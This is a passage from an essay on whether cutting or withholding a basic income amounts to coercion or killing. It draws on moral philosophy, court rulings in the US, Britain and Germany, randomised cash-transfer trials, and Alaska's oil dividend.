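Two later philosophers applied similar reasoning to poverty. Jeremy Waldron, in *Homelessness and the Issue of Freedom* (1991), starts from the fact that everything people do has to be done somewhere. A man with no home may have nowhere he is free to sleep if the law forbids sleeping in the park. G. A. Cohen, in *Freedom and Money*, gives the example of a woman who cannot afford the train fare to visit her sister in Bristol. She can physically board the train, but the staff would throw her off. Cohen concludes that money works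 like a permit, because it removes interference that would otherwise stop people from doing things.

If so, a state that never introduced a basic income would still be guarding the food that hungry people needed, so it could not claim to be a bystander. But the argument does not show that guarding it is wrong. The law also interferes with someone who tries to take a neighbour's last loaf, and most people would want it to. The argument also does not distinguish very well between the four cases, because property law applies in all of them.

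In *The Voluntary-Participation Ideal*, the philosopher Karl Widerquist reasons the same way in favour of UBI. He argues that benefits with work requirements rely on the fear of destitution, because without it nobody would have a reason to meet the requirements. With an unconditional income large enough to live on, people could refuse bad jobs, and employers would have to attract them with luxuries. He also sees the payment as a check on majorities, which may be wrong about what they can fairly demand.

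A basic income would be a better check on employers than on the majority that pays for it. Nieswandt (2020), in *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, points out that a new government can abolish a UBI, and that people who know this will probably behave differently from people with a secure income. She doubts that automation will end paid work. If it did, most demands on recipients would come from the state that paid them.

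Widerquist also gives a reason to see the payment as more than a gift. He imagines an island that needs a single well. Mr Howell offers to dig it alone in return for more land than anyone else. The others contribute by accepting less land. People in an automated economy could likewise be contributing when they leave the land and machines to their owners. A state that stopped their payments while still enforcing the owners' titles would be taking that contribution without paying for it.

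### Killing and letting die

Most people think killing is harder to justify than letting someone die. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard gives the example of a rescuer who is driving two badly injured men to hospital. It is permissible for the rescuer to drive past a third man in the path of a boulder if the other two would die if she stopped. But it would be wrong to clear the road by pushing the boulder onto him, even though one man dies and two are saved in both cases.

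James Rachels thought the distinction between killing and letting die had no moral weight of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with one who plans to do so but finds the boy unconscious under the water and lets him drown. The second man seems no better than the first. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels applied this view to people who do not give to famine relief.

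Warren Quinn thought that killing needs a stronger justification than letting die, but that an unjustified case of letting die can be just as bad. On this view, a government that let its opponents starve to stay in power could not excuse itself by saying that it had merely stopped helping them.

Someone can threaten a person's life without threatening to kill them. A lifeguard who won't throw a rope to a drowning man until the man promises him his vote is threatening the man's life, even though leaving him in the water would only be letting him die. If a state owed its citizens a basic income, it could threaten them in the same way by refusing to pay until they did what it wanted.

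### Withdrawing aid

Never helping someone is fairly easy to classify as letting them die, but stopping help is harder to classify. McMahan (2002) gives the most detailed account in *The Ethics of Killing*. He asks who provided the aid, whether it still depends on that person, and who created the danger.

Suppose a firefighter puts a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building. An enemy who pulls the net away kills the jumper. But if the firefighter moves it to save several other people, McMahan thinks the firefighter merely lets the jumper die, because he is withdrawing his own help before it has worked. In another of McMahan's examples, a man learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to sign away 10 per cent of the man's income to save the lives of people in a poor village. McMahan thinks that if the man phones to cancel the gift, he lets the villagers die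 rather than killing them.

Once aid can continue without the person who provided it, it is no longer his to withdraw. If a worker seals a cracked pipe at a factory and years later removes the seal, releasing chemicals that kill someone, he has killed that person, even though he put the seal there himself. It also matters who caused the danger. If someone poisons a man, keeps him alive for a while and then stops, the poisoning becomes a killing.

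Under these rules, a basic income looks like the gift to the village, since the state has to find the money again every month. A change of government makes no difference, because a new finance minister continues the predecessor's role, just as McMahan says a doctor who takes over a patient and disconnects the life support continues the role of the doctor who connected it. Shares the state has already given people look more like the sealed pipe. They pay dividends without further help from the state, so confiscating them from someone with nothing else to live on would be killing. This is a moral reason to prefer universal basic capital, in addition to the political ones.

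But McMahan's rules depend on who owns the aid. He says that aid that needs no further action can still count as the provider's if it draws on resources that "properly belong" to the provider. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), object that this makes the classification depend on a moral judgement. They suspect that McMahan calls some withdrawals "letting die" because he already thinks they are permissible.

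Persson and Savulescu propose distinguishing killing from letting die by causation alone. On their view, removing a patient's feeding tube changes something and so causes death, whereas failing to replace an empty bag of nutrition lets the patient die. This avoids the question of ownership, but it gives odd results for a basic income. Stopping the payments would be letting die if officials approve them separately each month, but killing if a computer pays automatically until somebody cancels the instruction, even though the recipients would be equally hungry in both cases. Persson and Savulescu could accept this because they don't think the distinction matters morally.

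Woollard explicitly makes ownership part of the analysis. She thinks that someone who takes a net away from a falling person to save his own wife allows harm if the net is his, but does harm if it belongs to the person falling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the view of Timothy Hall, who treats denying people resources as a separate category whose morality depends largely on who has a right to the resource. On both accounts, whether ending a basic income does harm depends on whether the money already belongs, in some sense, to the recipients.

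In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, McMahan (1993) is unsure how much the distinction between killing and letting die matters morally. He finds it hard to believe that the way someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than all the good in a human life.

### The four cases

The table assumes that the people affected have no savings, family or charity to turn to.

| Case | Coercion in Hayek's sense? | Killing or letting die, on McMahan's account? |
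|---|---|---|
| Parliament never introduces a basic income | Not by itself, though there may be a duty to rescue | Letting die, unless the state created the danger |
| Everyone's payment falls to $800 | No, because nobody can recover the money by obeying | Letting die, if the money belongs to the state |
| Only the opposition's supporters lose the payment | Yes, if they can recover it by changing sides | Letting die, if the money belongs to the state |
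| They lose it and the law bars them from land and tools | Yes, if obeying would end both measures | Killing, if they could have lived from the land |

A state that never introduces a basic income is the hardest to accuse of threatening anyone, because it has made no promise for people to rely on and is not using their hunger to get anything from them. The accusation is stronger if the state caused the need, for instance by giving common land to private owners and then keeping out the people who used to live there.

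The equal cut can be just as deadly without being a threat to anyone in particular. It may even be justified if a failed harvest has halved the food supply, since paying everyone the same amount of money as before will not feed them. The cut is much harder to defend if parliament makes it to lower taxes on people who are already rich, though even then it may count as letting people die rather than killing them.

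Withdrawing the payment from a single group best fits the ordinary idea of a threat, because the state plainly has the money and uses it to control people. The argument holds even if the withdrawal does not count as killing, but it requires that the government owe the group the same payment as everyone else, which a rule of equal payments would establish. If the excluded group is an ethnic minority, its members cannot avoid the cut by obeying, so for them it is persecution more than coercion, though others may still take it as a warning.

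The bar on land and tools removes most of the doubt. If the excluded people could have grown enough food on rented land, a government that bars them from it acts like the enemy who removes somebody else's net. The government would also be responsible for the danger, so it could no longer say that it had only stopped helping.

The last two cases differ only if land is available. If private owners hold all of it and will not rent any to people without an income, ordinary property law has the same effect as the special ban. This is Hale's point, and it would matter more if machines made land and energy so expensive that people could not provide for themselves.

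### Nozick and other means of survival

The philosopher Robert Nozick would reject the idea that recipients own the payment. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that a right to life is not a right to whatever a person needs to live, because other people may have rights over those things. On this view, taxing a fairly acquired machine to support strangers violates its owner's rights. Ending the tax would leave the money with the owner and take nothing that belonged to the recipients.

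But Nozick makes an exception that resembles Hayek's oasis. He says that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like for the water. The same applies to someone who already owned a water hole when all the others dried up. His general condition is that taking something out of common use must not leave others worse off than if it had stayed there. A researcher who makes a new drug from easily available materials satisfies this condition, because without the researcher there would be no drug.

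This suggests that people in an automated economy may have a claim on the land but not on the robots. If people could have survived by freely using fields and energy sources, but private ownership of these left them unable to, even Nozick's theory would require the owners to compensate them. The compensation might be small, since foraging could not feed everyone on a crowded planet. His theory therefore rules out a claim to an equal share of the machine economy, but it does not clearly allow owners to let everyone else starve.

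A more practical reply is that few people would die if a payment stopped, because most have savings, relatives or charities to help them. Someone who has saved $100 a month for two years has $2,400. That would cover the $100 monthly shortfall from the equal cut for two years, but it would replace a lost payment for less than three months.

After the equal cut, every recipient is short of money, so only people with other income can help. If the government instead excludes one person in a hundred, the other 99 each have $100 to spare after paying for subsistence, and about $9 from each of them would keep the excluded person alive. If it excludes ten in a hundred, the remaining 90 have $9,000 to spare, exactly what the ten need. If it excludes more, the remaining recipients don't have enough to spare to support them all. Relatives also provide less help if the government has excluded the whole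 family or punishes those who help.

The reply therefore works if the interruption is short or the cut is modest, but fails if a large group is excluded for a long time. Even a good chance of rescue does not settle who is responsible if somebody dies. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a poisoner's victim has a 20 per cent chance of surviving, but if the victim dies, the poisoner has still killed them.

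### Court rulings in the United States and Britain

The US Supreme Court has generally treated welfare as something the state may choose not to provide. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York welfare recipients objected that the city could stop their payments before hearing from them in person. The court ruled that officials must hold a hearing first, because an eligible person might otherwise have nothing to live on while they waited. A similar rule would protect someone whose basic income stopped through an error or a false accusation. But it would protect only people who qualify under current law, which the legislature can change. Two weeks later, in *Dandridge v. Williams*, the court let Maryland cap a family's welfare grant at about $250 a month however many children it had.

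*DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) comes closest to the distinction between killing and letting die. Social workers in Wisconsin received repeated warnings that a father was beating his young son, but they left the boy with him, and another beating caused permanent brain damage. The court held that the county had not violated the boy's constitutional rights, because the guarantee of due process limits what the state may do to people and generally gives them no right to its help, even when they need it to stay alive.

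The judges made an exception for people in the state's custody. If the state locks someone up, it must feed them, because it has taken away their ability to look after themselves. A lawyer could argue that barring people from land and tools has the same effect. But the comparison might fail in an American court, because the exception concerns physical confinement, and a person with no land or income is still free to move around.

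Excluding an unpopular group can also be unlawful if the only reason is a desire to harm it. The US Supreme Court used this reasoning in *Department of Agriculture v. Moreno* (1973) to strike down a rule that denied food stamps to households containing unrelated people, which Congress had apparently aimed at hippie communes.

That protection has not always covered political opponents. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, lost his Social Security pension after the United States deported him in 1956 for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld the loss 5–4, ruling that workers have no property right in their future pensions. Nestor had paid Social Security contributions, which people who have never worked would not have done.

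A British case is closer to the combination of exclusion and a legal bar. The government had refused support to some asylum seekers because they had not claimed asylum soon enough, and the law forbade them to work. In *Limbuela* (2005), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that leaving such people without food or shelter could amount to inhuman treatment under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges rejected the view that the state was merely failing to help, because its own rules had prevented the asylum seekers from supporting themselves.

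### The German right to a subsistence minimum

In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that everyone in need has an enforceable right to a minimum income, which the state has a duty to provide. It based this right on human dignity together with the constitutional principle of the social state. The income must cover physical needs such as food, housing and health, and some participation in social, cultural and political life. Parliament decides the amount, but must calculate what people need by a realistic and transparent method. The court rejected the existing benefit rates mainly because parliament had not done this properly.

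Under this ruling, a German parliament could not refuse to introduce a payment if people without wages or other means would starve without it. It could lower a generous basic income for everyone, as long as the remainder covered the minimum. In 2012 the court added that foreigners in Germany also have this right, and that the state may not reduce the minimum to discourage immigration.

The right can come with conditions. In 2019 the court reviewed a law that let job centres penalise unemployed people who refused a job or training. They could cut the person's standard allowance by 30 per cent after one refusal and 60 per cent after another, and could then stop all support. The judges accepted the 30 per cent cut if officials made exceptions for hardship and restored the money once the person cooperated. They rejected the larger cuts as the law then stood, partly because the government had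 too little evidence that such cuts worked.

They allowed complete withdrawal in one case. If someone refuses, without good reason, a suitable job that is actually available and would pay enough to live on, the state may treat them as able to support themselves. In the ethical argument's terms, this person has another way to survive. Under full automation the exception would no longer apply, because there would be no such jobs to refuse.

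In 2024, Parliament used the room left by the 2019 ruling to let job centres withhold the whole standard allowance for up to two months from people who repeatedly refused available work, while still paying for their housing and heating. The standard allowance for a single adult in 2026 is €563 a month, so a 30 per cent penalty is about €169. Under a government reform due to take effect in July 2026, someone who misses three appointments in a row can lose the allowance, and if they still do not appear, the job centre can stop paying their rent as well. These penalties are harder to reconcile with the 2019 ruling, because a person who misses an appointment has not necessarily turned down a way to earn a living.

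Missed appointments could also remain a reason for penalties even if there were no jobs left to offer. But a future German parliament could not simply abolish the right to a minimum income, even with the two-thirds majority it needs to amend the constitution. The constitution forbids amendments that affect the principles of human dignity and the social state, from which the court derived the right.

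## Randomised trials of basic income and related aid

Germany's constitutional court found too little evidence that harsh benefit penalties work. The best way to get such evidence is a randomised trial. Researchers choose by lottery who gets the money, so recipients differ from the other participants only by chance. If recipients later behave differently, the money is probably the reason.

Trials can test four claims made in arguments about basic income: that cash makes people idle, makes them more political, makes them less dependent on powerful people, and saves lives. Six trials are especially relevant.

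| Place and time | Who received aid | Aid | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | 1,000 low-income adults aged 21–40 | $1,000 a month for three years | 2,000 similar adults on $50 a month |
| Kenya, since 2018 | About 23,000 adults in 195 villages | $0.75 a day for 12 years or for two years, or about $500 at once | 100 villages without payments |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25–58 | €560 a month for two years | About 173,000 unemployed people on ordinary benefits |
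| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 people aged 21–40 who lived alone | €1,200 a month for three years | 1,580 similar people |
| Kenya, 2014–17 | More than 10,500 poor households | $1,000 in three instalments over eight months | Poor households in villages without payments |
| Brazil, 2012–13 | 615 rural families | A tank for storing water | 693 families without one |

The $1,000 grants and the water tanks were not basic incomes, but those two trials come closest to the questions of death and dependence.

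### Whether cash makes people idle

The research non-profit OpenResearch, which Sam Altman helped fund, ran the study in Texas and Illinois. Before the trial, participants' households had an average income of about $29,900 a year, so payments of $1,000 a month raised it by about 40 per cent.

The January 2026 revision of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that recipients worked 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and that the share with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower. Allowing for chance, the true reductions probably lie between 0.1 and 2.5 hours and between 0.8 and 7.4 percentage points. The estimated reduction in the share with a job is 2.3 points using surveys alone and 6.6 points using employers' records alone. The gap may be partly because the records miss some contract and gig work.

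Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. Households earned about 28 cents less for every extra dollar they received. Recipients got $950 a month more than the comparison group, which got $50, so a typical household ended up with about $680 a month more.

Recipients spent most of their extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in the time recipients spent on childcare or looking for work. Their jobs did not get better, and although they became more interested in starting a business, they were no more likely to do so. They felt better about their lives in the first year, but the effect then disappeared.

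The reduction in work grew for much of the trial and may have shrunk near the end, when recipients made more effort to find jobs. A payment that people expected to last for life might therefore reduce work more than a three-year payment does.

Other American trials had more encouraging results. On average, 30 of them raised the share of people with a job by 0.8 percentage points, according to *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. But only four of the 30 paid 500 people or more, and in a small trial a few people who happen to find or lose jobs can change the result.

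*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo by the Economic Security Project, which supports cash aid, goes further and concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. It combines randomised trials with weaker evidence from participants' own accounts and studies that did not assign cash by lottery. That evidence is especially weak for the years after the pandemic, when many people would have found work anyway. The OpenResearch estimate deserves more weight because the trial was large, paid more in total than most others and let researchers check people's answers against employers' records.

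In Finland the recipients were already unemployed, and €560 a month was about what they would have received in benefits anyway. Unlike with benefits, they kept the money if they found a job or stopped looking for one. *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, by Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, summarises the official evaluations, which found no effect on employment in the first year and perhaps a small increase in the second.

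Recipients who stayed unemployed looked for work about as hard as the comparison group. In the first year, 65 per cent of recipients voluntarily drew up a plan for finding a job, compared with 70 per cent of the others. Job centres did not know who was in the trial and issued penalty notices to a tenth of the recipients, but these did not affect their basic income. This suggests that fear of penalties is not the main reason unemployed people look for work. The test was imperfect, though, because many recipients also claimed other benefits that still required them to look for a job.

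Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, which the non-profit Mein Grundeinkommen ran with the research institute DIW Berlin, reported its results in 2025. Recipients worked about 40 hours a week on average, the same as the comparison group, and were more satisfied with their lives. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on working hours. If people's weekly hours typically differ from the average by about ten, chance could shift the estimated effect by nearly two hours either way, which is more than the reduction found in Texas and Illinois.

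Overall, people who receive cash work slightly less or about the same. After full automation, working less would hardly matter, and it would matter more whether people with a secure income still did anything that made others better off.

### Whether recipients can make an economy larger

The trial with the longest-running payments is in two poor rural counties of Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly pays every adult in some villages $0.75 a day for 12 years. This is enough for the most basic needs, such as staple foods. At the start, 85 per cent of households said they had gone hungry at least once in the past year.

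*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports that after roughly two years, the villages with 12-year payments had 25 per cent more non-farm businesses than the comparison villages. These businesses' revenues after costs (not counting the owners' own labour) were nearly twice as high. Most of the growth was in shops. People did not work less overall, but many shifted some of their time from other people's farms to working for themselves. Farm wages rose, which helped labourers but hurt those who hired them. Households consumed about 5 per cent more, mostly as food, and reported much less depression.

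Recipients in these villages increased total output, which contradicts one premise of the zero-sum argument, that recipients do not affect it. The money let people buy stock for a shop, and their neighbours had money to spend there. Similar gains would be much less likely after full automation, when a machine could probably run the shop more cheaply.

By the time of the survey, people on the 12-year, two-year and lump-sum plans had all received about the same amount of money, but only those on the 12-year plan expected much more. Their villages had grown more than those with two-year payments, and people in them were far more likely to join savings clubs. Banerjee and colleagues think a long stream of income makes it worthwhile to save up for a large investment. If so, part of the benefit comes from people believing that future payments will arrive, and a government whose promises they doubted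 would lose that part even if it never missed a payment.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The researchers did not expect the trial to be large enough to compare the plans reliably, and the difference in the number of businesses between the 12-year and two-year plans was small enough that one at least as large could arise by chance up to about one time in seven. Lump sums also did at least as well as the 12-year payments for business growth, so having enough money to start a business may matter more than having a guaranteed income.

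Land also became more valuable. Owners estimated that their land had risen in value by more than the money they had received, although they had not bought more. Some of the increase came from new buildings and other improvements, but Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the villages had also become more desirable places to live. Most households in the area owned land, so most recipients shared in the gain. In a country where most people rent, part of a basic income could end up with landlords.

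### Whether cash makes people more political

In Texas and Illinois, recipients had more money and slightly more free time, so they could have become the activists that Duvenaud predicts.

In *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, David Broockman and colleagues found no effect of cash payments on turnout or other political activity. Richer Americans vote more often than poorer ones, but the trial could rule out an effect as large as that pattern would suggest. Recipients' party loyalties, policy views, trust in government and support for democracy also hardly changed.

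In interviews, people in both groups who avoided politics mostly said that they found it too divisive or stressful, felt disillusioned with it, or lacked the energy to follow it, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. One recipient had decided that "my personal peace" mattered more than events in the outside world. Those who had become more active often gave reasons unrelated to the money, such as a new friend who took them to political events.

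Recipients also became warmer towards both their own and other racial groups, by about two points on a scale from 0 to 100. This is the opposite of the rivalry Duvenaud fears, but no group in the trial was competing with another for the payment. Some evidence also suggested that recipients came to see work as more important, even as a condition for government help. Living partly on free money does not seem to make people more willing to give it to others without conditions.

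Recipients also thought more highly of their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the payments. OpenResearch suggests that the money put people in a better mood, which made them view politicians somewhat more favourably. A governor who did control the payments might gain far more.

The trial gave recipients no reason to campaign. A non-profit paid them, they knew the amount and the end date, and no election could change either. The results therefore cannot show what people would do if they had to campaign for their income.

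The Finnish money came from the state, and voter turnout did rise a little. In the municipal elections of April 2017, about four months after the payments began, turnout was 36 per cent in the comparison group and 2.9 percentage points higher among recipients. Hirvonen and colleagues had official voting records for only 655 recipients, so the difference amounts to about 19 extra voters. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to six points.

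The increase was larger and more certain among people whose age, education and other characteristics made it hard to predict whether they would vote. Their turnout rose by 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and by 4.9 points in the national election of 2019, after the payments had ended. Turnout changed little among people who almost always or almost never vote.

Hirvonen and colleagues think turnout rose because of the way the state treated recipients, since officials could no longer threaten to take the basic income away. Extra income was probably not the cause. Turnout rose by 5.4 points among recipients who stayed unemployed, who had about the same income as the comparison group, but not among those who found jobs and had more money. The trial was too small to be sure that the effect differed between these two groups.

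The trust figures fit this explanation. Recipients trusted parliament 0.17 standard deviations more than the comparison group did, which would move someone with average trust past about 7 per cent of the population. Recipients also trusted politicians and other people more.

These answers come from telephone interviews in the last three months of the trial, and only 28 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the comparison group agreed to be interviewed. People who were pleased with the payment may have been more willing to talk. Hirvonen and colleagues adjusted for differences in age, education and similar characteristics, but this cannot fully remove any bias caused by gratitude.

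If the result is right, a state payment does not have to make citizens resent their government or each other. However, politicians had fixed the amount in advance, and recipients trusted them more when officials had less discretion. This supports paying a basic income by rule, but it is weak evidence of how people would feel if groups had to compete for larger payments.

### Water tanks and favours from politicians

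Clientelism is an arrangement in which politicians give people favours in return for their support. It is common in the dry north-east of Brazil, where many poor families depend on local politicians when something goes wrong. In 2012, an election year, 21 per cent of people surveyed there had asked a candidate for private help. About a third of the requests concerned health care and a quarter concerned water. Politicians granted roughly half of all requests.

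Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, tested what happens when families need this help less. They worked with a Brazilian non-profit to build tanks that hold up to 16,000 litres of water from rain or delivery trucks. Figueiredo's *Is vulnerability a determining factor in clientelism?* reports that the study covered 1,308 families.

Families with a tank were 3 percentage points less likely to ask a politician for help, a fall of 17 per cent. Most people had no close tie to a politician, and their behaviour did not change. Among people who probably had one, requests fell by 10.9 points, or 38 per cent. The overall effect remains when the researchers leave out requests for water, so the tanks seem to have made people less dependent in general. The effect also lasted into the year after the election.

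The tanks also changed how people voted. Brazil's ballot is secret, but each voter is assigned to a particular voting machine, and the researchers could find out which one. Because of the lottery, more families with tanks were assigned to some machines than to others in the same polling place. By comparing the machines' vote totals, Bobonis and colleagues estimate that a tank made a person 10.1 percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor seeking re-election.

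Such small differences are hard to measure, and Bobonis and colleagues do not claim that the voting result settles why people changed sides. In a later paper, *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"*, they report that an outside team reproduced their results. This rules out calculation errors but does not show whether a trial somewhere else would find the same effect.

The study also used differences in rainfall to measure the effect of becoming poorer. When a municipality had an unusually dry year, the share of people requesting private help rose by about 2.3 percentage points. People who lose part of their livelihood apparently turn to politicians for help, which gives the politicians more power over them.

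This result is the best experimental support for the fear that economic dependence weakens people's votes. The Brazilian mayors already had some of the leverage that worries Kulveit and colleagues, and they seem to have lost votes when families needed them less.

The trial supports basic income only if politicians cannot use the payment as a political favour. A family that has a tank keeps it whoever wins the election, so a tank is more like universal basic capital than a monthly payment. A national basic income could also free people from depending on a local mayor, but they would then depend on the national government. If ministers could choose who received the payment, it would be a political favour too.

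GiveDirectly's village payments go to each adult separately. This reduces dependence inside the family, because a woman who leaves her partner keeps her payment. Most other cash programmes that researchers have studied pay the household.

### Cash and infant deaths in Kenya

Few trials can measure an effect on deaths, because few participants die. A trial of 3,000 Americans aged 21 to 40 would be very unlikely to detect a change. A larger GiveDirectly programme in Kenya made this possible. It covered 653 villages and gave families living under thatched roofs $1,000 each, about three quarters of a poor household's annual spending.

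Researchers returned in 2023 and asked women in the villages about all the children they had given birth to. In *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) estimate that the cash reduced deaths before the age of one by 48 per cent, from about 40 in every 1,000 births to about 21. This includes some benefit from money that neighbours received and spent locally. A simpler comparison of villages gives a fall of 44 per cent. Walker and colleagues tested several outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. After they correct for this, a result as strong as the 48 per cent fall would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

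The effect depended on when families received the money. When they were receiving it in the month of the birth, there were about 40 fewer deaths per 1,000 births. When the last instalment arrived before the final three months of pregnancy, there was essentially no effect, probably because families had already spent the money. If this is right, a newborn could die because a payment came a few months late, even if the family eventually got the full amount.

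The money seems to have helped partly by letting women rest. In the three months before a birth and the three months after, women in recipient households worked 24 fewer hours a week, a fall of 53 per cent. They were also healthier, and births in hospitals rose by 45 per cent. An evaluation based only on earnings would have counted the reduction in work against the programme.

The main weakness is that the figures rely on families' memories, sometimes of events more than ten years earlier. But parents are unlikely to forget the death of a child, and the treated and untreated villages had similar death rates before the programme. A smaller trial in Rwanda also pointed towards fewer child deaths, with two among families who received cash and 13 in the comparison group. However, Walker and colleagues note that this result was not statistically significant after a similar correction.

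American recipients did not see comparable benefits. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the OpenResearch payments reduced stress and improved access to food, but only for a short time. Recipients also used hospitals more. They already had some access to food and emergency care, so an extra $1,000 a month was much less likely to save someone's life.

Cash is also not the cheapest way to prevent deaths. GiveDirectly says its programmes will always cost more per life saved than the programmes it compares them with. A state that cut cash payments but kept health care and food aid might therefore cause fewer deaths than one that cut all three.

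The Kenyan results give only indirect support to the claim that withholding a basic income would threaten life. They show that giving money to very poor families can keep babies alive. After the programme ended, the death rate in the treated villages returned to about the level in the other villages, so families were no worse off than if they had never had the money. They still had their farms and their work, whereas people who had given up every other livelihood because they relied on a basic income could end up much worse off than before.

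### What no trial can show

In all six trials, donors or small public budgets provided the money, so recipients gained without any obvious group having to pay. Payments to the Kenyan villages came to about 15 per cent of what similar villages normally spent, and nearly all of the money came from outside. If Kenya funded the payments by taxing people in Nairobi, village shops would gain customers and Nairobi shops would lose some. A trial that compared villages with each other would measure the gain but not the loss in Nairobi.

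Randomised trials are a poor test of whether redistribution is zero-sum, because they measure how a payment affects recipients, and sometimes their neighbours, but not how funding it would affect taxpayers. Payments to whole populations, such as Alaska's oil dividend or Iran's cash transfers, are better evidence on this point, although they were not randomised.

Recipients also did not have to compete for the money. A lottery had already determined who received it, and no participant could get more by persuading the organisers that another group deserved less. Most of the Finnish comparison group did not know they were in an experiment, so they could hardly resent the people who received the basic income. Newcomers to the Kenyan villages did not qualify for payments, which settled in advance who counted as a member. Researchers can at least use survey experiments to ask people how they would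 react to a rival group's gain.

Small trials also do not create a large group of voters with an interest in keeping the payment. Support within Finland's governing coalition faded soon after the trial began, and it became clear that the trial would not be extended. The two thousand recipients, in a country of more than five million, had little power to change that. A national basic income would have millions of defenders, which could make it much safer, but they could also split into groups that fought over shares.

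Recipients also had other means of support. In Texas and Illinois, 58 per cent had a job at the start, and the researchers excluded people who received certain disability benefits, partly so that nobody would lose essential support. The Finnish payment was too small to replace help with housing. The Kenyan payments were closest to subsistence level, but most households also had a farm.

Nobody used the money in these trials to control the recipients. The US organisers even kept paying people who stopped answering surveys. To directly test the fear that payments will be cut off, researchers would have to make people depend completely on a payment and then stop it at random or demand obedience. No ethics committee would allow this, so the evidence has to come from cases where governments have cut people off.

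Everyone also knew in advance when the payments would end, which gave people time to look for jobs, as many in Texas and Illinois seem to have done. A government that stopped payments to punish its opponents would probably not give them three years' notice.

The 12-year payments in Kenya are due to end in 2030. By then, some recipients will have received them for their whole adult lives, because teenagers in those villages become eligible at 18. The researchers could return after the last payment to find out how well people cope without an income they have planned around for years, and whether the shops it helped create survive.

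## Populations that already live on state payments

Alaskans can vote for a larger oil payment from their state, unlike participants in a basic income trial, and they have argued about the payment for more than 40 years. Kuwait, Norway and Iran have also shared oil money with their people, and every rich democracy pays pensions to people who have stopped working. Governments have run these schemes for long enough to face elections, budget crises and falling oil prices.

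| Recipients | Who sets the payment | Who gets nothing | What people fight over | Whether recipients affect the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaskans | The legislature and the governor | New arrivals and many prisoners | Dividends, schools and taxes | Yes, by working and by saving oil money |
| Kuwaiti citizens | The emir and his ministers | Most migrants and some former citizens | Who counts as a citizen | A little, since most revenue comes from oil |
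| Norwegians | Parliament | People who live abroad, in most cases | How much of the oil fund to spend | Yes, mainly by working and paying taxes |
| Iranians | The government and parliament | Afghan refugees and, later, richer households | Fuel prices and who qualifies | Yes, by working and by wasting less fuel |
| Pensioners in rich democracies | Parliament | Younger people | The pension age and workers' taxes | A little, since workers pay for most of it |

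### Alaska's dividend

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into a Permanent Fund, which invests it in shares, bonds and property. Since 1982 the state has paid residents, including children, an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The state originally planned to pay $50 for each year a person had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959, so a resident of 20 years would have received $1,000 and a newcomer $50. The US Supreme Court struck down this plan before the state could pay anyone. People now qualify after a full calendar year in Alaska, though a year in prison for a serious crime disqualifies them.

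For decades legislators followed a formula in state law. They took 21 per cent of the fund's income over five years and divided half of that equally among everyone eligible. For example, if the fund earned $20 billion in five years and 600,000 people were eligible, each would get $3,500.

Then oil prices fell, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the transfer for dividends from $1.362 billion to $695.65 million, which left each person with $1,022, according to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). A state senator and two former legislators sued and lost. The court held that the legislature's use of the fund's income goes through the normal budget process, including the governor's veto, as Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* reports. The constitution protects the money in the fund, but the formula for paying dividends was only an ordinary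 law.

One official halved the dividend even though it was popular and paid nearly everyone the same amount. In 1999, more than 80 per cent of voters had rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on government.

| Year | Payment per person |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2022 | $3,284, including $662 for energy costs |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,200, including $200 for energy costs |

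A 2018 law let Alaska spend about 5 per cent of its Permanent Fund's average value each year on public services as well as dividends, so the two now compete for the same money. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026) reports that the fund has grown to $91.9 billion and that its $3.8 billion transfer provides about two thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. A dividend of $1,000 per person uses about a sixth of the transfer.

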